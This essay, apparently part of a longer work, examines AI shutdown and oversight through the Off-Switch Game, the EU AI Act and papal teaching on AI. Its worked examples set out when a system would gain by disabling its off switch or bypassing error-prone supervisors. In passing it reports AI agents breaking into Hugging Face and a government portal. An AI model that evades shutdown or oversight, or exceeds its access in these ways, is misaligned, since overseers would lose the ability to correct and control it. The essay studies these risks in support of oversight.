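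In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can go ahead without asking, which includes disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action to a person and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot is built to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is, because nobody can write down everything she wants.

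In an invented example, the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |

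Asking is best because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is harmful. Preventing a loss of 20 in one case out of five raises the average value from 4 to 8. The robot learns something about what is good for her from her decision to press the switch, so it has a reason to ask even if it doesn't fear her or respect her authority.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some chance to the action being good and some to its being harmful. The result depends on the person choosing for a reason. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting.

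Real people make mistakes, so suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or harmful. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 8(1 − *e*) points to the average, and allows a harmful one with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Asking her therefore yields 8 − 12*e* points on average, which is more than the 4 points for acting without asking only if *e* is below one third. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot whose only goal is her good does better by ignoring the switch.

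A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot's confidence matters as much as the person's competence. If the robot in the example were 99 per cent sure that its action was good, asking the person would be the better choice only if that person erred less than about 2 per cent of the time. Few supervisors are that reliable, so a robot that was wrongly 99 per cent sure would bypass nearly all of them.

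Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking, which they call Δ, is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here σ² measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as it gets better for her, which is roughly how sensible her choices are. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and |μ| is the value that the robot expects to lose on average if she overrules it for no good reason. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working if it is uncertain enough and she is sensible enough.

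Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that making the robot as uncertain as possible makes it less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing. The loss is greater when the robot has many actions to choose from, as an AI agent on the internet does. They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

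Much of the work this requires has to happen before anyone uses the system, because a company that waits until an emergency to test it will learn the results too late to use them. The system's makers have to train it to treat an order to stop as evidence that it may be making a mistake, and then test whether it stops, including when stopping keeps it from finishing its task. They have to find out whether its supervisors can tell a good action from a harmful one, and give them better information if they can't. Somebody also has to check what the off switch doesn't stop, such as a scheduled job on another server.

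The robot in the game already aims at the person's good, so the game leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. An agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, or to satisfy an imaginary scorer, is not trying to find out what people want, so a person's decision to press the switch gives it no reason to stop. As far as anyone knows, current AI agents don't calculate like the robot in the game either. The result shows what kind of system would have a reason to accept correction, but not that anyone has built one.

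Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from how she uses the off switch. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. This is close to what researchers call the "problem of fully updated deference", which is roughly that a machine has less reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can from them.

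Nate Soares and colleagues took a different approach in 2015, trying to make a system indifferent to being switched off rather than giving it a reason to accept it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 how some learning systems could learn the best behaviour even when people sometimes interrupt them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who do not see everything. In practice, a manager who sees only a weekly summary has no good grounds for deciding whether to press the switch.

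### The European version

The EU AI Act makes a similar demand a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust machines too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

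These duties closely match "understand, correct or stop". A company that fails to meet them may not put its high-risk system on the European market. The religious documents leave the reader to infer a consequence like this.

But whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, not on how much it can do by itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of recent changes to the Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk uses. The list probably doesn't cover an agent that handles repairs for a private landlord, or one that researches medical spending and breaks into a government website. The Act also exempts systems built only for military use, so Article 14 doesn't cover the weapons about which the popes make their strictest demands.

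The duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that on 24 July the EU published an amendment delaying them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

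That is a reasonable ground for postponing fines, since companies need to know what will count as a working stop procedure, but it doesn't justify having none in the meantime. A firm that sorts job applications in 2027 with software nobody can override would not yet be violating Article 14, but it would already fall short of what Leo asks for in paragraph 105, which has no starting date. Data Protection Report adds that companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. That helps with the "informed" part of oversight, though employees also need the authority to stop the system.

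### Oversight in name only

An AI system can make the decisions in practice even when a company has appointed someone to oversee it and given them a way to stop it. Francis described a case of this kind to the G7. When deciding whether to let a prisoner serve his sentence at home, some judges use software that predicts whether he will offend again. The software may draw on his ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. The judge still signs the order, but Francis warned that this practice sometimes risks letting a machine make the final decision about a person's future.

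The judge has the legal power to disagree with the software, which is enough to satisfy a rule that requires only a human signature. To exercise real control, she also needs to know what the prediction is based on, have time to consider the prisoner himself, and be able to disagree without damaging her career. She will probably follow the software's advice if releasing a man against it could ruin her but following bad advice could not.

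The off-switch calculation also shows that poor oversight can give a system a reason to avoid supervision. Suppose the letting company's night clerk, with six seconds for each message, is wrong 45 per cent of the time. With the numbers used above, asking him is worth 2.6 points and acting without asking him is worth 4, so a system built to serve the company's real interests would do better not to ask. The company would also have created a moral crumple zone, in which the clerk takes the blame.

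Outsiders cannot tell whether a supervisor is really checking an AI system by counting how often the two agree. A judge who has followed the software's advice 500 times may have checked it each time and found it sound. A better test is to insert mistakes on purpose, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If a clerk who reviews messages to tenants approves a planted one that says to ignore a smell of gas, the company has stronger evidence of a problem with the job than of a fault in the clerk.

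Large systems make even honest oversight difficult. The Vatican concedes in paragraph 53 of its note that no one person can completely oversee the vast datasets that AI systems use. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to let AI agents read many of the transcripts. The religious principle doesn't seem to forbid such help, just as a doctor may rely on a laboratory. But someone must be able to check a sample of the AI's work and stop the whole operation if the sample looks bad. If nobody can do that, the argument from responsibility to control implies that the company should run a smaller operation.

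### Who holds the switch

Suppose engineers solve all these problems for one company. Its directors thoroughly understand its AI system, which does exactly what they want and stops the moment they tell it to. The company has not lost control of the system, but the people whose jobs, loans and news depend on it may have no control over it.

Leo XIV would not accept this arrangement. In paragraph 71 he applies the Catholic principle of *subsidiarity*, under which people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected. He argues that large technology companies, rather than the state, are the highest level of power in the digital world. In his view, they must therefore allow independent checks, be transparent about their algorithms, give fair access to data and provide a way for people to seek redress. In paragraph 108 he adds that communities must be able to help oversee AI rather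 than just receive decisions made elsewhere.

Leo even objects to making oversight the public's only role. In paragraph 109 he asks for communities to be able to make choices and corrections, rather than be left with "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". The letting company's tenants would want to be able to phone a person about a repair request that was wrongly closed. On Leo's view, they should also have had some say earlier, when the company decided to assume that a tenant who doesn't answer within an hour no longer needs the repair.

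The same concern shapes his view of *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In paragraph 107 he writes that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". A perfectly obedient system that the directors could switch off would pass the off-switch test, but it would not meet this standard because a few people would still determine its morality.

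However, spreading control more widely can make a system harder to stop. Leo also asks in paragraph 109 for universal access to AI technologies. If a company met this request by publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, thousands of people would have copies. Each person could switch off their own copy, but no one, including the company and governments, could recall or switch off all of them.

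The conflict is smaller if people separate the power to stop a system from the power to start it. On many trains, any passenger can pull the emergency brake, but only the driver can drive. A regulator, a court or a tenants' association could likewise have the right to halt a system or demand changes to it without owning a copy. The right would need limits, because some of them would halt a system for bad reasons and harm a hospital that depends on it. But the independent checks and means of redress that Leo asks for in paragraph 71 are mostly powers of this kind, and a company can grant them without releasing anything it could not take back.

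## Does the principle support slowing or forbidding the most advanced AI?

The surest way for a company to avoid releasing something it can't take back is not to build it, and the duty of control suggests an argument for that. The argument is that people must not start a system that could foreseeably escape their control for good, and nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, so nobody should build one until somebody does. The first premise comes from the religious principle, once it includes a duty to keep the means of preventing harm. The second is a factual claim that theologians have to take from engineers.

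Religious authors have asked for restraint and have also said that people are responsible for AI, but these positions don't have to be connected. A church could want slower AI development because it fears job losses and believe, for other reasons, that people are responsible for what their machines do.

### What the encyclical asks for

In paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV gives responsibility as his reason for going slower with AI. He writes that people who ask for caution, careful testing and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" are not against progress, and he calls such requests "an exercise of responsible care for the human family".

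But he refers to "adopting" AI, and slower adoption need not slow development. If a letting company waits a year before buying an AI agent to handle repairs, the firm that makes the agent can still spend that year training a more powerful one. The firm would have less money from sales, though investors might make up the difference.

Leo asks for slower adoption because technology often grows faster than the "awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions" that could govern it. If that is the problem, slowing development would help at least as much, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal while the company was running them internally. Leo's reason would also support going slowly until the safeguards exist, whereas a six-month pause, like the one in the 2023 open letter, would end whether or not anyone had used the time.

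In paragraph 107 he asks for a politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating", this time for a different reason. He thinks people should be able to discuss openly which values companies give AI, and going slower would give communities time to take part and ask questions. This would be a reason for delay even if engineers had proved a system safe.

Paragraph 110 contains the word that newspapers quote most, "disarm". Leo describes a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", driven by the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance, and he wants to free AI from that mentality. This comes close to criticising the main work of the leading AI companies. However, he criticises the motive, and a company could say that it is training the same model for a better reason. He adds that disarming AI doesn't mean rejecting technology but "preventing it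 from dominating humanity".

Pope Leo XIV explained what he meant by disarming AI when he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. In the address, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI must be disarmed "in a similar sense". He wanted to remove the thinking that turns AI into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must be at the service of all, which suggests that people should keep using it. The comparison therefore seems to give limited support to a ban on superintelligence, even though nuclear disarmament means getting rid of the bombs. Leo added that disarming was not enough and that "We must build", and he asked his audience not to fear AI.

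### What Leo has said about a pause

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed calls for a slowdown. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, told Reuters that "this is not happening on day zero for the Holy See", according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an article for the Jesuit magazine America, Wysocki (2026) also writes that the pope had discussed a pause well before September.

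That is fair if a pause means any deliberate slowing down, but misleading if it means that companies stop training more powerful systems, which is what most people in the AI debate mean by it. Leo's paragraphs on governing AI don't use the word "pause", and his statements in the following weeks were no more specific.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What Leo said about restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Address to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences | AI has brought new dangers to security and peace, and leaders must "govern wisely" |
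| 25 September | Speech at the Élysée Palace in Paris | People risk losing their humanity amid a "paradise of machines" and urgently need education in ethical discernment |
| 28 September | Press conference on the flight to Rome | Experts' warnings are serious, and AI needs limits and government regulation |
| 30 October | Address to AI researchers at the Vatican | People must sometimes reject applications of AI, and the world needs institutions to oversee it |

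Reporters sometimes made these statements stronger. A news report about the Paris speech, reposted by the website Celebitchy, says Leo appealed to AI developers and politicians "to slow down", but in the sentence it quotes, he asks for education. The New Indian Express' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* says he called in the encyclical for "a slowdown of the technology", but paragraph 106 refers to adopting it more slowly, and only at times.

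On the flight, a journalist asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. He replied that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that experts' concerns were not "fake news". Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* quotes him as saying the Vatican was looking for ways to ensure that "AI does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity". He also warned against letting the race toward artificial general intelligence dictate how AI develops.

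This is much closer to the safety researchers' argument than anything in paragraphs 106 to 110. If there is a point at which AI could destroy humanity, and the aim is not to reach it, then somebody has to stop before then. Leo didn't say who, or how they would know they were close. He was relatively optimistic because enough people were seriously interested in the risks. He also said that no one was arguing for "no limits" and "no government regulation". But The New Indian Express reports that Donald Trump had just dismissed calls for regulation and called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax".

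Leo asked governments to ban autonomous weapons, but he did not ask companies to stop training larger models or propose a ban on superintelligence in any of these statements. One explanation for his caution is that the encyclical says the Church does not claim to offer a definitive opinion on many concrete questions and encourages honest debate among experts, in a sentence quoted in 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова за диалог между науката и етиката*. How large a model people can safely train is one such question.

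### The meeting of 30 October

A month later, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute brought the experts together in Rome with the Vatican's new commission on AI, which Leo had set up in May under Cardinal Michael Czerny. According to RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*, they met in the Casina Pío IV, a villa in the Vatican gardens, and some of them had an audience with the pope that morning. Czerny asked them "Who should do what?" and said he wanted to move from words and ideas to policies.

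Stuart Russell gave the bluntest answer. According to 24 Chasa, he said that the leading developers are trying to create superhuman machines and themselves admit that success would very probably kill everyone on Earth. He wanted them to turn instead to technologies that remain under human control and protect human interests. He overstates what developers admit, since some of them consider the danger remote. But his request doesn't depend on that claim, because even a small chance of killing everyone would be a reason to build something else.

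Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, recalled that heads of large AI companies themselves forecast a future in which AI takes the lead and people lose control of it. He asked the Vatican for strong moral leadership to help steer AI onto a better path. Benanti said that people had agreed on principles for years, and that those who build and study these systems were now asking for something harder: binding rules, institutions that can check compliance, and a specific person responsible for every decision made with a machine's help.

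The first of the pope's five considerations, which TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji. "Istnieje niebezpieczeństwo* reports at some length, contains his clearest argument that human responsibility can require restraint. He said that because people develop AI, its future depends on their decisions, so they have "the responsibility to guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications", in the English wording of Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. On this view, people who help build a dangerous system cannot excuse themselves by saying it was inevitable.

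In his other considerations he denied that machines are persons, ruled out delegating certain decisions, and asked that technology serve the common good. According to Letters from Leo, he also objected to people who see AI "merely as a race to be won", because they forget those who are left behind. His last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that the principles are known but the world lacks international institutions that can put them into practice. According to Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026), his assessment of progress so far was roughly "We are not yet doing enough".

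Russell's request overlaps with Leo's, but Russell objects to a goal of research, building superhuman machines, while Leo speaks of rejecting *applications*, which are usually things people do with a system once they have it. A hospital, for example, can reject an application of AI by refusing to let software choose which patients to treat. A rule about applications would have come too late when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the company was still finding out what its models could do and there was no application to reject.

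Leo's request for institutions partly fills this gap, since he wants them to be able to examine and challenge decisions about "the development and use" of AI. An institution with that power could forbid a company to begin a training run or approve it. Leo mainly wants this oversight to exist, whereas Russell also has a particular decision in mind.

That makes his request easier to support, because someone who thinks Russell's forecast is far-fetched can still want independent inspectors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that today's methods will lead to humanlike intelligence, spoke at the same meeting and afterwards called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders".

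In the October address, Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. In a post on X reported by Aaj Tak, he warned that AI and unregulated automation could endanger countless jobs. Neither appeal would stop a company from building a superintelligence for office work.

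### Texts that ask for a ban

Some religious figures have gone further than the pope by signing documents alongside AI researchers. The most explicit is *Fraternity in the Age of AI*, an appeal written for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity at the Vatican in September 2025, though it isn't church teaching. Its signatories include Benanti, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

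The signatories say AI must be "a tool, not an authority". They call it morally unacceptable to build systems that people cannot control, and they want the law to prohibit it. From this they conclude that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public has clearly consented. They state separately that only humans have moral and legal agency, that AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects", and that responsibility lies with developers, companies, users and governments.

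The appeal contains both ideas, but it bases the ban on the need for human control, not on the clause about responsibility. Deleting that clause would not weaken the case for a ban. To connect responsibility to the ban, a reader has to add the premise that people who must answer for a system may not build one that makes answering for it impossible.

When Leo says that machines are tools, he is describing all machines. The appeal's signatories instead demand that machines remain tools, which a machine can fail to do. Their demand implies that people shouldn't build a system that would not remain a tool in the signatories' sense.

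The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Benanti and some American evangelical leaders signed it, as did atheists, businesspeople and politicians of both parties. The text contains nothing specifically religious and doesn't discuss who is to blame for what AI does.

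Its introduction contrasts innovative AI tools, which may bring health and prosperity, with the superintelligence that companies are also trying to build. This contrast may confuse a Catholic who has learned from Leo that every machine is a tool, but he can accept the substance. The condition about scientific consensus applies the duty of control to a system that doesn't exist yet. The condition about public support resembles paragraph 107, because it would forbid even a safe superintelligence if only a few people had chosen it.

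*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closer to connecting human responsibility with the risk of losing control. Its supporters want powerful AI systems to have an off-switch, and they oppose legal personhood for AI. If an AI system had a legal right to go on existing, its operator might need a court's permission to switch it off, and an agent could copy itself to another server in less time than a hearing takes. Refusing personhood therefore keeps shutdown quick as well as keeping the makers responsible. The connection isn't strict, because legal persons don't always have a right to exist, and courts routinely wind up companies, which are legal persons.

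### The case for building it anyway

Someone who accepts everything the Church teaches about responsibility could still reject a ban, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* gives that position some support. It takes existential risk seriously, but it raises the subject in paragraph 101 through autonomous weapons, and in paragraph 102 it refers to "theoretical risks" and puts misuse first. On this ordering, governments should concentrate on criminals and armies before they worry about a superintelligence.

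The Vatican approved the note eighteen months before the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents were far from existential, but they make it harder to call the underlying problem theoretical. Leo's remarks on the plane suggest that his own ordering of the risks may have changed. Putting misuse first is not an argument against limiting the most powerful systems, because a terrorist can do more with a stronger system, and a limit on how powerful systems may become would also limit what he could do.

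A believer may also think that responsibility requires people to build. In paragraph 111 of the encyclical, Leo writes that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. If AI could find a cure for a childhood cancer ten years sooner, those who forbid it are responsible for the delay. Aquinas uses the example of a helmsman to show that a person can be to blame for what he fails to do.

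This objection is serious, and supporters of a pause too often ignore it. But its force depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much danger it would avert. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, an invented figure. With eight billion people alive, and counting only lives, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 8,000, because one eight-thousandth of eight billion is a million. Catholic ethics doesn't settle such questions by counting alone, but the calculation shows that someone can favour waiting without thinking disaster likely.

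Forgoing superintelligence also rarely means forgoing all AI. A program that predicts how proteins fold can help in the search for medicines without sending emails or running code on other people's servers. The developers Russell wants to redirect could keep making such programs. A ban on superintelligence would lead to deaths only to the extent that some cures depend on it, and nobody knows how many do.

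The calculation also assumes that a delay lowers the risk, which opponents of a pause deny. They say that if careful companies stop, careless ones will build the most advanced AI first. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of the data company Palantir, makes the same argument about countries. Letters from Leo, which is not a neutral source, reports that he accused the pope in June 2026 of "working for the Chinese Communists" and in September called him their "useful idiot". Palantir sells software to armed forces, so Thiel has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. An American who thinks China will not slow down can sincerely believe that the responsible thing is for the United States to build the most advanced AI first.

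Whether he is right depends on what the winner would have. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for one of two rival countries. The first number in each cell is the value if whoever races will control the result. The second is the value if there is a 40 per cent chance that a race ends with nobody in control, an outcome worth nothing to anyone.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
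|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 / 3 | 1 / 0.6 |
| We race | 4 / 2.4 | 2 / 1.2 |

If control is certain, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. With the 40 per cent risk of losing control, racing is still better against a rival who races, but worse against one who holds back (2.4 rather than 3). Each country would then prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other was doing so too.

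Thiel's argument is therefore strong against a country slowing down alone, but much weaker against an agreement that each side can check. This gives some support to Leo's emphasis on institutions, since inspectors would let each side know that the other had stopped. Thiel objects to such institutions too, and has warned in a series of lectures that a global regulator would serve the Antichrist. The oversight Leo describes is much more modest than a world government. In paragraph 64 of the encyclical, he asks for more effective international institutions that respect the diversity of peoples, but he hasn't said how to keep a body strong enough to halt an AI project from becoming oppressive.

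Others think a papal appeal would fail. Matthew Sanders, who runs Longbeard, a company that makes AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who called for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because AI is a geopolitical issue. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to explore a way of notifying each other of AI incidents, The New Indian Express reports, but that is far less than a halt, so Sanders may be right about the outcome. Still, an appeal can be correct even if governments ignore it, and popes have condemned many wars without preventing them.

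In November 2025 Leo described innovation as a possible form of participation in creation and asked people who build AI to use moral discernment. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, responded with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Because Leo was asking developers only to build carefully, the episode shows how little restraint some investors will accept, but it offers no argument against a pause.

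A safety researcher could instead object that Leo asks for too little. In paragraphs 102 to 110 he worries about biased decisions, opaque software, monopolies and exploited workers, but he doesn't mention a system that resists correction or escapes its makers' control. He puts "alignment" in quotation marks and calls it the moralisation of machines, although the researchers who work on it are often just trying to make a system stop when told to. He also wants AI to be accessible to everyone, which is dangerous if nobody can recall the system.

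Part of this complaint is unfair, because Leo says in paragraph 97 that he isn't offering a comprehensive treatment of AI, and he has since spoken openly about the risk to humanity. If he had written mainly about rogue machines, he would have had less to say to someone whose benefits an algorithm has stopped. But a company that reads only the encyclical could conclude that it may train whatever it likes, as long as it is transparent, shares the benefits and listens to the communities affected. To find a reason not to start a training run, it would have to combine the responsible care of paragraph 106 with the admission in paragraph 98 that nobody, including the designers, fully understands how these systems work.
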